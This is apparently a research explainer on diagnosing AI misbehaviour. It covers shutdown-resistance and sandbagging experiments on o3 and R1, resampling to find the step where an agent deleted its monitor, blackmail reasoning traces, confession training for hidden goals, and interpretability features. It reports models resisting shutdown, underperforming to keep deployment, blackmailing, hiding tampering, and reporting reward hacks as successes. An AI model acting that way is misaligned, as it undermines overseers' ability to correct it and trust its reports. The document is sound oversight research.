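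Using weaker instructions, Palisade told models that the computer held the only copy of them and that they would never run again. Resistance rose substantially in every model tested. This is the best evidence in the dispute for a motive beyond finishing the task, but it isn't strong, because Palisade thought the models had probably recognised the unrealistic claim as fiction. A commenter rewrote Palisade's prompt as scoring rules that awarded points for allowing the shutdown. With these rules, the OpenAI models tested resisted in at most 1 of 100 runs, and in at most 2 of 100 when the prompt also contained a similar line about never running again.

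Investigators could add the same threat to the version in which Gemini complied 84% of the time. They would also need a version in which the shutdown destroyed something equally important but unrelated to the model, such as the only copy of a research archive. If compliance fell only when the model itself was at risk, confusion about the maths task would be a poor explanation for the drop.

### The arithmetic test

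The dispute over o3 concerns the arithmetic test on which DeepSeek R1 underperformed, mostly out of confusion. If a model scored above 50%, its developers would refuse to deploy it and would remove its knowledge of arithmetic, a process called unlearning. o3 deliberately scored low in 31.6% of runs.

Singh and colleagues tried to remove the confusion without telling the model to do its best. They made two separate edits:

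- They deleted a sentence saying that the test would help decide whether the model could be deployed, labelled the passage on consequences as a comment for developers, and padded the documentation so that the passage looked less like an instruction.
- They moved the passage into a log of past changes. A note there explained that the developers had removed it because models should not see the threshold during testing, but that the policy still applied.

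In both versions, a high score would still have kept the model from being deployed, so a model that wanted to be deployed had as much reason as before to fail. Yet o3 stopped underperforming entirely, and R1's rate of underperformance fell from 60.5% to as low as 4.2%. Singh and colleagues concluded that confusion explained nearly all of the behaviour in both models, though elsewhere in the post they were more cautious about o3 because OpenAI does not release o3's full reasoning.

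Even R1's full reasoning leaves some doubt. In an example the researchers chose to illustrate its confusion, R1 considers whether to give correct answers or avoid being too good. It then writes "The goal is to be deployed" and decides to get at least five of the ten questions wrong. That goal could be R1's guess about what the user wanted, or it could be R1's own.

### Schoen's objection and Singh's reply

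Bronson Schoen challenged the conclusion about o3 in the comments. He had worked on *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI that used a similar test. The study found that o3 underperformed at least partly to avoid losing its deployment or its abilities. Schoen stressed that it did not claim o3 was trying to preserve itself. He also thought it unwise to apply a finding about R1 to another model.

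Aditya Singh immediately agreed that the post's concluding sentence was too strong and said he regretted it. But he did not find the other study's evidence compelling either, and gave a reason for doubting each part of it.

The study found that o3 kept underperforming until the prompt contained a quite forceful instruction not to. Singh pointed out that a gradual decline in underperformance fits both explanations. As the instructions become clearer, a confused model becomes surer of what the user wants, and a model that wants to be deployed has a stronger reason to give up that goal.

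The study also found that o3 underperformed only when a high score threatened its deployment or its knowledge. Singh suspected that the prompt caused this pattern, because it began with a statement that the developers wanted to see whether the model could be deployed. A model could infer that the user hoped to deploy it, then learn from the documentation that a high score would prevent deployment. This conflict would not arise if the penalty were, say, that the developers lost their jobs, so the model might be confused only in the deployment versions.

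Finally, o3 had graded transcripts of its own runs and concluded that nobody would believe it was merely confused. Singh replied that a model's opinion of a transcript need not match what it was thinking during the run, and that researchers could get an equally damning interpretation by telling o3 that another model's transcript was its own. Schoen answered that his argument did not depend on the self-grading, which appeared only in the study's qualitative notes.

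The important argument was about the prompt. To settle it, Singh proposed removing the mention of deployment from the prompt and then varying the consequences again. Schoen already had the data, with 200 runs for each version. No prompt wording produced statistically significant underperformance when the penalty was a control consequence, which did not involve deployment or unlearning. When the penalty did involve deployment or unlearning, many wordings that did not mention deployment still produced significant underperformance.

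Singh accepted that these results answered his objection. A generally confused model should also have been confused by the control consequences, and the opening sentence could not explain the results of reruns that omitted it. Schoen added that a version of o3 from before its safety training had shown no coherent pattern of underperformance, which any explanation would also have to account for.

When Singh asked, Schoen confirmed that the study claimed only that some fraction of the underperformance, above zero, came from wanting to be deployed. He also agreed that the results in Singh's post, taken alone, were consistent with confusion. Singh conceded that the post's results for o3 could mislead readers and that the post should have discussed the earlier study or left o3 out. He still felt confident about R1 but thought it would be worth running the consequence tests on that model too. A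 later post from the same group, *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, includes R1 but not o3 in its list of benign explanations.

The evidence now favours Schoen's modest claim, but it does not show how much of o3's behaviour came from wanting to be deployed, or whether o3 wanted deployment for its own sake. For example, o3 might have believed that its developers would be better off with a deployed model, even when nothing in the prompt suggested this.

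### Can an edit clear a model?

Singh and Schoen never agreed on what the edits had shown. Schoen said, "I don't think this is evidence of anything." He would bet that for almost any misbehaviour, some combination of changes would make it disappear, even in a model deliberately trained to underperform. An investigator who found such a combination could then claim that the model had been confused. If a company caught a model underperforming in real use, edits like these would not reassure him.

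Singh answered that he had not searched for a combination that worked. He had aimed the edits only at confusion and had ruled out anything that told the model not to underperform. He had also developed them on R1 and applied them to o3 unchanged.

Both can be right, because a successful edit is much weaker evidence of confusion if the investigator tried many others first. Suppose, for illustration, that an edit would stop the behaviour 90% of the time in a confused model and 10% of the time in a deliberately underperforming one. If one edit, chosen in advance, stops the behaviour, confusion becomes nine times as likely relative to deliberate underperformance as it was before. If the investigator tries 20 such edits and their effects are independent, the chance that at least one stops the behaviour in the deliberately underperforming model is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Knowing only that at least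 one of the 20 worked is then almost worthless as evidence of confusion.

Singh's procedure was much closer to the single edit than to the 20. But nobody has measured how often his edits would stop a model that was underperforming on purpose, and the figure could be far higher than 10%. One edit, for instance, was a note in the log of changes that the developers wanted to test o3's abilities without the threshold affecting the result. A confused model would learn from this what its user wanted, but a model with a mild wish to be deployed might also learn it and give way, as the commenter on the shutdown experiment suggested. If the edit stopped 80% of models that were underperforming on purpose, its success would be almost no evidence of confusion.

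Schoen also warned that investigators who readily accept confusion in a model's reasoning as an explanation will miss real misbehaviour. A model sometimes reasons its way to the conclusion that the user wanted whatever it was about to do. When its reasoning fully settles on that conclusion, the model is as hard to classify as the one whose "biased reasoning" Anthropic counted as misalignment.

His position also has a weakness, because if no edit that stops a behaviour can ever count in a model's favour, investigators have no way to clear a model that really was confused. The consequence tests suggest a solution, because their results could have either supported or undermined Schoen's claim. The claim would have been hard to defend if o3 had underperformed just as often when the penalty fell on someone else.

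An experiment on models whose motives are known could settle whether Singh's kind of edit is informative. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* proposes building two models that take the same bad action, one for misaligned reasons and one by mistake, and seeing whether investigators can tell them apart. The researchers tried a rough version with a payment task. One model had secret instructions to send money to an address that differed by one letter from a friend's. The other paid its friend, and the researchers then changed the address throughout its transcript so that it seemed to have made the same payment innocently.

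For the arithmetic test, researchers could train one model to score low in order to keep its deployment and another to misread the documentation as an instruction to score low. They would adjust the training until both underperformed about as often as o3 did. Investigators who did not know which model was which would write down their edits in advance and apply the same ones to both. If only the confused model stopped underperforming, Singh would have good reason to treat the edits as evidence that o3 was confused. If both models stopped, the edits could not have ruled out that o3 scored low to keep its deployment.

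The strength of the trained motive would matter a lot. A model trained to protect its deployment above all else would probably ignore the edits, which would make Singh's method look better than it is. The researchers would need several versions of the deliberate model, including some with only a weak motive to be deployed, since that is all Schoen claims for o3.

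## Finding the step that decided the outcome

Changing the prompt can show what an agent was responding to, but not when it became likely to misbehave. An agent that deletes its monitor at step 64 may have been almost certain to do so from step 30. Investigators can look for that point by resampling, which means restarting the agent many times from a chosen step and counting how often each outcome follows.

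### How resampling works

To measure the effect of one step, an investigator does the following:

1. Restore the transcript and files as they stood just before the step, let the agent continue many times, and count how often the bad outcome follows.
2. Do the same from just after the step.
3. Subtract the "before" rate from the "after" rate.

If hₜ is everything that happened up to and including step t, then

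effect of step t = P(bad outcome | hₜ) − P(bad outcome | hₜ₋₁)

An agent restarted from before the step may do something else, so the formula compares the step it took with what it usually does at that point. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measures the same quantity for coding agents, using the chance of success instead of the chance of a bad outcome. The effects of all the steps add up to the total change in the chance of the outcome over the episode. If an agent deletes its monitor in 4% of runs from the start, and did so this time, its steps together raised the chance by 96 percentage points, from 4% to 100%.

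Measuring every point in a 64-step transcript with 50 runs each would take more than 3,000 runs. A binary search takes far fewer, because each restart point shows which half of the remaining transcript contains the rise. The figures below are illustrative.

| Restart after step | Runs that end in deletion | The rise lies between steps |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 45 of 50 | 0 and 32 |
| 16 | 3 of 50 | 16 and 32 |
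| 24 | 4 of 50 | 24 and 32 |
| 28 | 44 of 50 | 24 and 28 |
| 26 | 5 of 50 | 26 and 28 |
| 27 | 42 of 50 | 26 and 27 |

After 300 runs, the investigator knows that step 27 raised the chance of deletion from about 10% to 84%. The standard error of that difference is about seven points. Suppose that at step 27 the agent opened the monitoring module and read its code.

The search works well only if there is one large rise. If the chance of deletion grew by 1.5 points at every step, the search would still end at some step, but that step would be no more important than its neighbours. The search would also miss a rise that later steps reversed. Shen and colleagues therefore began with a coarse scan, mostly every five or ten steps, and searched only the intervals with the largest changes. They then added runs at both ends of the biggest one. This took an average of 331 restarts per transcript.

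Every restart also requires restoring the agent's environment to its earlier state. Shen and colleagues did this by rerunning the recorded commands and comparing each result with the record, which worked for 70 of 94 transcripts. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) shows that restored copies can match one another and still differ from the original run. Its experiments used a fixed script in place of a model, with tools that failed at random. Copies restored from the same snapshot behaved identically in all 24 situations tested, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshot had left out the random number generator's state, and saving it removed the differences.

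An investigator should therefore compare restored runs with the original as well as with each other. But the final score was the same in every case, so the flaw may matter little to someone who only wants to know how often an outcome occurs.

### Deleting a sentence and keeping it out

Investigators can apply the same method to single sentences of a model's reasoning. But when they delete a sentence, the model often produces the same idea again, because the prompt and earlier reasoning that led to it are still there. Deleting the sentence once can therefore make an essential idea look unimportant.

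Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, dealt with this by resampling repeatedly. They restarted the model at the target sentence and searched the new text for the sentence closest in meaning. If it was close enough to count as the same idea, they restarted from there, and repeated this until the idea no longer came back. The number of rounds measures how persistent the idea is. To measure its effect, they compared the outcomes of runs that contained the sentence with those of runs in which the idea never returned.

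The researchers used this method to study blackmail. In their scenario, a company's AI model learns from emails that an executive is having an affair and will wipe the model at 5pm. They took 20 reasoning traces that ended in blackmail from each of four open models, including DeepSeek R1, and generated 100 continuations for each sentence. An AI judge sorted the responses into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

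Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", were the easiest to remove, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Removing them changed the outcomes by only 0.001 to 0.003, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. This means the rate of any outcome changed by less than four percentage points on average. Removing sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect. When Macar and colleagues deleted sentences only once, all the categories looked about equally important.

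The method itself partly produces the result for plans, because runs in which the model never returns to a blackmail plan will mostly be runs without blackmail, whatever the deleted sentence did. The same bias should have made self-preservation look more important than it was, so the finding that its effect was tiny is more convincing.

The finding is good evidence that a reviewer shouldn't treat "My primary goal is survival" as the reason for the blackmail just because the model wrote it. But it doesn't show that the models had no wish to survive. After a sentence about survival is removed, the emails still contain the threat, and a model could respond to it without writing about it. The prompt also contained the instruction about pursuing goals, and removing that instruction sharply reduced blackmail by Claude Opus 4.1. Macar and colleagues call their finding suggestive, not definitive.

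Replacement sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern had almost no effect on blackmail when the researchers wrote them or copied them from elsewhere. Similar sentences that the model produced at the same point had much larger effects, and some stopped blackmail completely. An investigator who types a sentence into the reasoning and sees no change may only have shown that the model ignores text it would not have written.

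### Sentences about an earlier copy

Singh and colleagues used repeated removal in the evaluation tampering case, where DeepSeek R1 hid what an earlier copy of itself had done. As R1 wrote its reasoning, they kept resampling to remove sentences about the earlier copy, and deception fell from 46.9% to 33.0%. These sentences were therefore part of the cause. But this drop was only about a third as large as the one from attributing the note to a developer, which had cut deception to 7.4%. R1 could still read who had written the note, and that may have influenced it without appearing in its reasoning.

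Singh and colleagues also measured the effect of individual sentences in one deceptive trace and one honest one, with 50 restarts before and after each sentence. In the deceptive trace, the sentence that increased deception most was "However, the previous instance already did the tampering", which raised the rate by about 21 percentage points. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the standard error of such a difference can reach ten points and checking dozens of sentences creates false leads, just as trying many edits does.

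In the number-guessing game, resampling showed that the important part of the reasoning often came early, where few readers would look for it. Kimi K2 Thinking raised the idea of cheating at a median of 88% of the way through its first block of reasoning, but the chance of cheating was often high long before that. In some runs, a reviewer who marked "maybe we can cheat" as the turning point would have been hundreds of paragraphs late. Runs that began by considering the rules and how the task would be graded cheated about 80% of the time, while runs that began with the mathematics rarely did. When the researchers restarted the model from two different opening paragraphs, it cheated in 65% of runs from one and 38% from the other.

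### Asking a model to find the failing step

Resampling takes a lot of compute, so many researchers instead ask a language model to read the log of a failed task and name the step responsible. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the standard test, Who&When. It contains failure logs from 127 systems in which several AI agents work together, with labels for the agent responsible and the decisive step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports that the original methods named the right step in 25.5% of cases on one part of the test and 8.8% on the other.

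Newer models do better. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested several of them on short logs, averaging 9 steps, and long logs, averaging 29.

| Model | Right agent, short logs | Right step, short logs | Right agent, long logs | Right step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
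| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 51% | 57% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57% | 43% | 68% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

The percentages imply only 28 long logs, so the gap between 36% and 39% is a single log. But even the best model named the wrong step in most long logs. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* reports that its specialised framework, AgentRx, was 23.6 percentage points more accurate at locating failures than methods that only prompt a model.

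High scores on these tests can also be misleading. Naagarajan and Streif found that always naming the last step, without reading the log, matched the label 67% to 96% of the time in their tests. In many of the failures, the agent gave up, and by convention the label marked the step where it gave up. On failures whose decisive step they could confirm by replaying the run, the same rule did no better than chance.

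Another way to get reliable labels is to cause the failure deliberately. *Who&When Pro* (2026) did this 12,326 times by exactly replaying the start of a successful run and then inserting one error. But inserted errors can leave traces. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one part of that benchmark, no reasoning followed the faulty step, so a rule that picked the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7% of the time.

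### Testing the answer by rerunning

Shen and colleagues tested four AI judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, on 47 failed attempts by a Qwen model to fix real software bugs. They asked each judge to name the agent's first mistake, then compared the answers with restarts of the same runs, which showed where the agent's chance of success dropped. Only 7 of the judges' 188 answers named the step with the largest drop. At 66% of the steps they named, the chance did not drop at all. The two GPT-6 judges also found a mistake in eight of ten successful runs. A human engineer wasn't clearly better at finding drops. Ten of the steps the engineer labeled were tested, and the chance of success did not drop at five of them.

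This comparison is somewhat unfair to the judges. A real mistake causes no drop if the agent usually recovers from it, or if it would usually have made the same mistake at that point. The reference answer is also uncertain, since the full procedure found the same decisive step only 28% of the time in simulations based on the measured curves. Shen and colleagues accept that matching the exact step is a poor way to score a diagnosis. Their results are more persuasive on where to restart a failing run. They estimate that restarting where the measurements indicated would raise the success rate from 44% to 57%, while restarting at the step a judge labeled would lower it by 3 to 8 points.

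*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested how well 13 models could diagnose 62 failures from a simulated retail office. Each model chose a step and a replacement action, and the original agent then continued five times from the corrected step. As a control, the agent also continued five times after its own original action, because agents sometimes succeed on a second attempt. Replaying the original action at a random step led to success 27.7% of the time. Grok 4.7's corrections helped most, raising the success rate 51.3 percentage points above the control. However, no difference between the models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

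In one failure, the agent sent a customer an incomplete email at step 43. Nine models rewrote the email, and with each rewrite the agent succeeded in four or five of five continuations, compared with one of five in the control. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed a refund at step 42, and the agent failed every time, compared with three successes in five continuations with the original refund. Five runs are too few to measure these effects precisely, but the example shows why a plausible diagnosis needs testing. GPT-6 Astra agreed most often with the other models about where runs had gone wrong, but ranked eighth at repairing them.

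A successful repair doesn't prove that the replaced step caused the failure, because a good action can make up for an earlier error. In the email case, two Claude models instead made the agent look up an order at step 34, and the agent succeeded in three of five continuations, compared with none in the control. So two different steps could each be a reasonable answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that this is common and that benchmarks should accept several explanations of the same failure.

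### Why there may be no decisive step

Sometimes an agent's chance of success falls a little at a time. Of the 47 failures that Shen and colleagues measured, only 17 had a single drop that accounted for at least half of the loss. In the other 30, the loss was spread over many steps.

Macar and colleagues found the same pattern in reasoning. They took 40 reasoning traces in which a model had followed a hint to a wrong answer without mentioning it. Then they removed the hint, kept some of the opening sentences, and let the model continue. The more sentences they kept, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, and the rate usually rose gradually. The hint had slightly influenced many choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider, so a reviewer searching for a single dishonest sentence would probably not find one.

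An agent can also fail by not doing something. Naagarajan and Streif define a decisive step more strictly, as an action after which the goal can no longer be reached. In customer-service tests, only 66 of 596 failures had such a step. In most of the rest, the agent stopped while it could still have succeeded. Similarly, an agent that notices a security hole and never reports it may have had dozens of chances to do so, with no single missed chance deciding the outcome.

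The outcome may also have been nearly certain from the beginning. If an agent deletes its monitor in 98% of runs, no step in the transcript can raise the probability of deletion more than two points above where it started. The cause is then in the prompt, the files or the model's training, and an investigator would learn more by changing the prompt than by searching the transcript.

### What the step reveals about knowledge

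The steps that decide an outcome often look harmless. In the failures that Shen and colleagues studied, the agent was only reading something in 81% of the decisive steps, compared with 75% of all steps. In one case, a file search at step 6 led the agent to the wrong part of the program, and its success rate fell from 9 of 32 runs to none. The search changed nothing in the program and gave the agent no reason to think it had gone wrong, so a step can decide the outcome without the agent realising it. These failures were not deliberate, and nobody has made the same measurements on a large set of cases of deliberate misbehaviour.

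The deleted monitor raises the same problem. At step 27, the agent read the module's code, which might contain both a half-second delay and a line that sends reports to the security team. Reading that code would make the agent more likely to delete the module whether it wanted speed or wanted to avoid oversight.

Once the investigator knows the step, the next experiment needs far fewer runs. Suppose that removing the reporting line, both from the file and from the transcript's record of what the agent read, halves the rate of deletion. If the runs start at the beginning of the episode, the rate would fall from 4% to 2%, and it would take about 580 runs of each version for that difference to equal two standard errors. If they start just after step 27, the rate would fall from 84% to 42%, and about ten runs of each would be enough. That would make it practical to test the delay, the reporting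 line and several harmless edits. The results would apply only to agents that had already taken those 27 steps, which includes the agent in the flagged episode.

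## Questioning the model and examining its internals

Asking the agent why it deleted the monitor is the easiest way to investigate, because it takes only one question, whereas reruns can take hundreds of attempts. But the answer may be deliberately false, and even an honest answer may not identify what caused the behaviour. Investigators who have the model's weights can also examine its internal activity, but they then have to interpret it.

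### How the question affects the answer

In the funding email study, Singh and colleagues asked Kimi K2.5 about its motives in several ways. In one, they took 70 runs in which it had disclosed the surveillance to investors and asked why it had wanted to email an investor. The model could answer that it was protecting someone about to make a major financial decision, that it was holding the company to account through the investor's power to withdraw money, or that it had another reason. It chose protection all 70 times.

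This fits the reruns, in which the model disclosed most often to people with money at stake. But the wording of the protective option included the point that silence could directly harm the investor, so a model that picked the kindest answer would also have chosen it every time. The question also didn't include objecting to the surveillance among the possible motives. The researchers treat the result as corroboration rather than proof.

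They also had the model write a note justifying each change to the email. In the whistleblowing runs, an AI judge found that 100% of the notes cited investor protection, 97% legal compliance and 84% ethical concerns. Removing the ethical content had reduced whistleblowing more than any other single edit, even though ethics was the least cited of the three. The notes show which considerations the model treated as supporting its decision, but a consideration can appear in every note without having much influence.

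When the researchers made the model rank its top five motives, it most often put human rights first, followed by legal compliance, professional integrity, investor protection and avoiding risk. This time its answer matched the reruns on the main cause. Investor protection ranked fourth even though it had appeared in every note.

Investigators should make a model choose between motives instead of letting it endorse all of them, and they should vary the order and wording of the options. The model ranked human rights first and legal compliance second whether the question was in the first person or the third. The change in wording does not seem to have affected the ranking, but the consistency also suggests that the model may have worked out its answer from the scenario, as an outsider would.

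Investigators can do better by asking the model for a prediction that they can check with reruns. Singh and colleagues gave the model the episode up to the point where it would consider the legal review, and asked what it would do. It predicted that it would disclose the problem in 78% of cases, compared with 65% when it actually did the task. In the case of the deleted monitor, an investigator could ask the agent whether it would still have deleted the module if the module had been fast, then speed up the module and rerun the episode.

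When the researchers changed the product to track vehicles, human rights disappeared from the notes and ethical reasons of any kind fell from 84% to 26%. Even investigators who don't trust such self-reports as an account of the cause can use them to check whether an edit changed what the model was considering.

### What agents disclose without being asked

Most agents finish with a report to the user, which is a kind of self-report. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* compared these reports with the agents' reasoning in coding tasks where a test conflicted with the written specification. In 454 of 467 cheating episodes, the agent recognised the conflict in its reasoning, and in 163 it considered whether a grader, reviewer or auditor would notice. Only 259 reports disclosed the conflict even partly, and some of those mentioned the special behaviour without saying that it broke the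 specification.

An agent may therefore have noticed a problem that it doesn't mention. It may also have prepared its explanation with the reviewer in mind. When a cue led one agent to expect a reviewer, it worked on a justification for cheating instead of deciding not to cheat.

A report that presents a shortcut as a success is harder to interpret. In *BAITBENCH*, an AI classifier found that agents identified the shortcut but presented it as a successful strategy in 291 of 681 reward-hacking runs (43%). Some of these agents may have been hiding something, but others may have thought the shortcut was a clever, legitimate solution. Asking them directly whether the user would approve would tell investigators more than rereading their reports.

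### Training a model to confess

A model can hide its goal by answering direct questions falsely. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tried to make GPT-4.1 more honest by training it on 770 short exchanges. In each one, the model answered a school-level factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then always said honestly whether its answer was true. None of the examples involved secret goals.

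The researchers then gave the model tasks of 20 to 150 turns, each with a second goal in the system prompt and an instruction to keep that goal confidential. In one task, the model had to organise a day trip while sharing the user's location indefinitely with an outside email address. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model whether it had a hidden objective.

They scored the answers with a measure called F1:

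F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of confessions that are true, and R is the share of secret goals that the model confesses to. The trained model scored 0.98. The original model scored 0 because it always denied having a secret goal. When there was no secret goal, the trained model falsely confessed in at most 1% of cases.

Even an error rate this low matters when misalignment is rare. With equal numbers of runs with and without a secret goal, an F1 of 0.98 and a 1% false confession rate imply that the model admits to about 97% of its secret goals. At the same rates, 1,000 alerts, 20 of them misaligned, would produce about 19 true confessions and 10 false ones, so roughly a third of the confessions would be wrong.

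Li and colleagues also asked the model to describe its goal. It revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, whereas the original model revealed none. A multiple-choice question followed by more open ones worked best, and starting with open questions led to more denials. Li and colleagues think that one honest answer makes another more likely. Questions about harm worked worst, partly because some of the goals, such as booking an overpriced flight, weren't obviously harmful.

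In a further test, they gave the model an innocent cover story to use if it let slip that it had a second goal. In three of the four tasks, the cover story made no difference to how much of the real goal the model revealed. They also tried a technique that pressures an untrained model into confessing. It extracted every detail from Claude Sonnet 4 when there was no cover story, but when there was one, Claude mentioned the cover story in 97% to 100% of trials. An investigator who pushes a model hard enough may therefore get a plausible but false confession.

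The training seems to work by teaching the model to say what it believes. Li and colleagues showed this with difficult questions that GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong. When they trained it to admit errors based on the correct answers, which it didn't believe, most of the benefit disappeared. Much of it returned when the admissions they trained it to give matched its mistaken beliefs.

As a side effect, training reduced how often the model followed the system prompt when a user's instruction conflicted with it, from 72% of the time to 61%. Li and colleagues think a weaker tendency to obey the order to keep quiet probably contributed to the confessions but is unlikely to be the main explanation.

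A more serious limitation is that the secret goal was in the prompt, so the model only had to reveal something it could read, and investigators could find the goal in the transcript without a confession. The model confessed to having the goal whether or not it had carried it out, and success at the secret goals ranged from 45% to 100%. The agent that deleted its monitor had no such instruction, and if training gave it a goal of avoiding oversight, it might not be able to describe that goal. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their results might not extend to goals acquired in training.

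### Whether models can observe themselves

A sincere answer is useful only if the model has some access to what happened inside it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) sets four conditions for calling a self-report introspective:

- **Accuracy:** the report describes the internal state correctly.
- **Grounding:** the report would change if the state changed.
- **Internality:** the model doesn't infer the state by reading what it has already written.
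- **Metacognitive representation:** the model has some internal recognition of the state before it puts it into words.

The last condition excludes some answers that look right. Suppose researchers push a model's internal activity towards the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about" and then write "love" because of the push, without having recognised anything beforehand.

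Researchers can test whether a model's reports are grounded in its internal activity by changing that activity while keeping the visible text the same. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) made such changes at different positions and examined whether the model's reports followed them. This tests grounding more directly than asking the model for its motive, because the researchers know what they altered.

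The evidence from such experiments is mixed. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and it did so better than a second model trained on records of the first model's behaviour. This suggests the first model had some private information. But Song and colleagues found that models' judgements about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than other models' probabilities.

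*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examines two kinds of experiment that had seemed to show introspection. In the first, models predicted labels derived from their own internal states. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did just as well, so the models might not have introspected. In the second, models had to detect tampering with their internal states, but they couldn't reliably distinguish it from changes to the input. They may have noticed only that something was unusual.

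Models do seem able to describe their general character with some accuracy. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained versions of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, which made them more harmful in general, and then retrained them on correct examples. Across 15 versions, the models' ratings of their own harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79 with their measured harmfulness.

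The models' self-ratings became less accurate after retraining. On a scale from 0 to 1, the harmful trivia models averaged a measured score of 0.71 and a self-rating of 0.62 before retraining. Afterward, their measured score was still 0.43, but their self-rating was only 0.14. A company that relied on self-ratings to check a repair would have thought these models much safer than they were. Even an accurate rating of a model's character does little to explain why it took a particular action.

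### Why a fresh copy is not a witness

Unlike a person, a language model normally keeps nothing from a finished episode except the text that someone saves and gives back to it. If an investigator pastes the transcript into a new conversation and asks "Why did you do this?", the new copy has to interpret the text as any other reader would, so its answer fails the internality condition even if it is correct. This is one reason o3's judgement of its own transcripts was weak evidence about what it had been thinking.

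An investigator can come closer to questioning the original by giving the same model exactly the same text, in the same positions, and then adding a question. A language model's internal activity depends on its weights and the text so far, so this recreates the earlier activity apart from small numerical differences. The model's answer could draw on that activity, although whether it does is the unsettled question about introspection. This method requires the original version of the model and its full reasoning. An outside investigator with only a summary of the reasoning would be questioning the model in a different state.

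In a similar test, Li and colleagues had their confession-trained model answer questions about transcripts from the original GPT-4.1. It detected secret goals slightly less well than in its own transcripts, revealed considerably fewer details and no longer reliably resisted the cover stories, but it still did much better than the original model. A different model trained to confess could therefore get much of the same information from the text.

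*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) describes a good check on whether a self-report adds anything. A model writes a sentence and then guesses its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. A second model sees the same prompt and sentence and guesses the first model's temperature. If the second model is just as accurate, the first model's answer is not evidence that it has special access to its own state. In the case of the deleted monitor, investigators could also ask an unrelated model for the motive and test both models' answers with reruns.

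Models can still be useful for assessing their own conversations. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude Fable 5 assess each conversation for misuse straight after responding. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. But it mainly had to judge whether the user's request was harmful, which is visible in the text, so the result is little evidence of how well Claude would report its own motives.

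Sometimes nobody can question the model. After agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts. They could not query the main model, and OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) searched the investigators' 91-page report and OpenAI's 51-page one and found no mention of the model's internal activations. The agents had researched how to alter their transcripts, so a record of internal activity would have been a useful second source.

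### How researchers find features

At each step, a language model represents the text so far as long lists of numbers called activations. No single number usually has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that breaks the activations down into parts that people can interpret more easily. Finding these parts takes three steps:

1. Researchers run the model on a large amount of text and record its activations at one layer.
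2. They train the autoencoder to rebuild each activation from a small number of active features.
3. For each feature, they look at the passages where it is most active and the words it makes more likely, and give it a name.

In a common version, the rebuilt activation is

â = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where b is a constant, each d is the fixed direction of one feature, and each f is how strongly that feature is active. Most of the f values are zero. Training minimises the difference between the original activation a and the rebuilt one, along with a penalty for using too many features:

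‖a − â‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

Although the f values are measurements, a feature's name is somebody's interpretation. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5, published with the model, describes a feature that Anthropic called "fraud/deception". This feature was active in text about scams and made words such as "fake" and "disguise" more likely. It was also active when someone asked the model to play a customer in harmless call-centre training. This activity may have reflected a check for deception or a judgement that the roleplay was deceptive, and Anthropic couldn't rule out the second explanation.

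This warning applies to the case in which Opus 4.5 withheld search results. Researchers had planted fake results reporting that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team amid a scandal, and the model kept this from the user. If a "deception" feature had been active, it would have been consistent with the model covering up for its developer, but also with the innocent explanation that the model suspected a prompt injection (text planted to take control of a model) and ignored it as it had been trained to.

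Investigators can easily observe the behaviour, but they have to infer what the model took the articles to be. They could test this by planting equally damaging articles about another company. The model should report those articles if it was protecting Anthropic, but still leave them out if it took the originals for a prompt injection.

### Tracing an answer to a feature

An active feature may have nothing to do with what the model does next. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, describe OpenAI's method for finding features that are likely to have caused an unwanted answer. ("Latent" is another word for a feature.)

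The direct approach would be to set one feature to its average level and measure how much less likely the answer became. OpenAI typically uses an autoencoder with two million features, so doing this for each one would take far too long. Latent attribution estimates the effects from a single calculation of how the answer's probability responds to small changes in the activations:

δ = −(g · d)((a − ā) · d)

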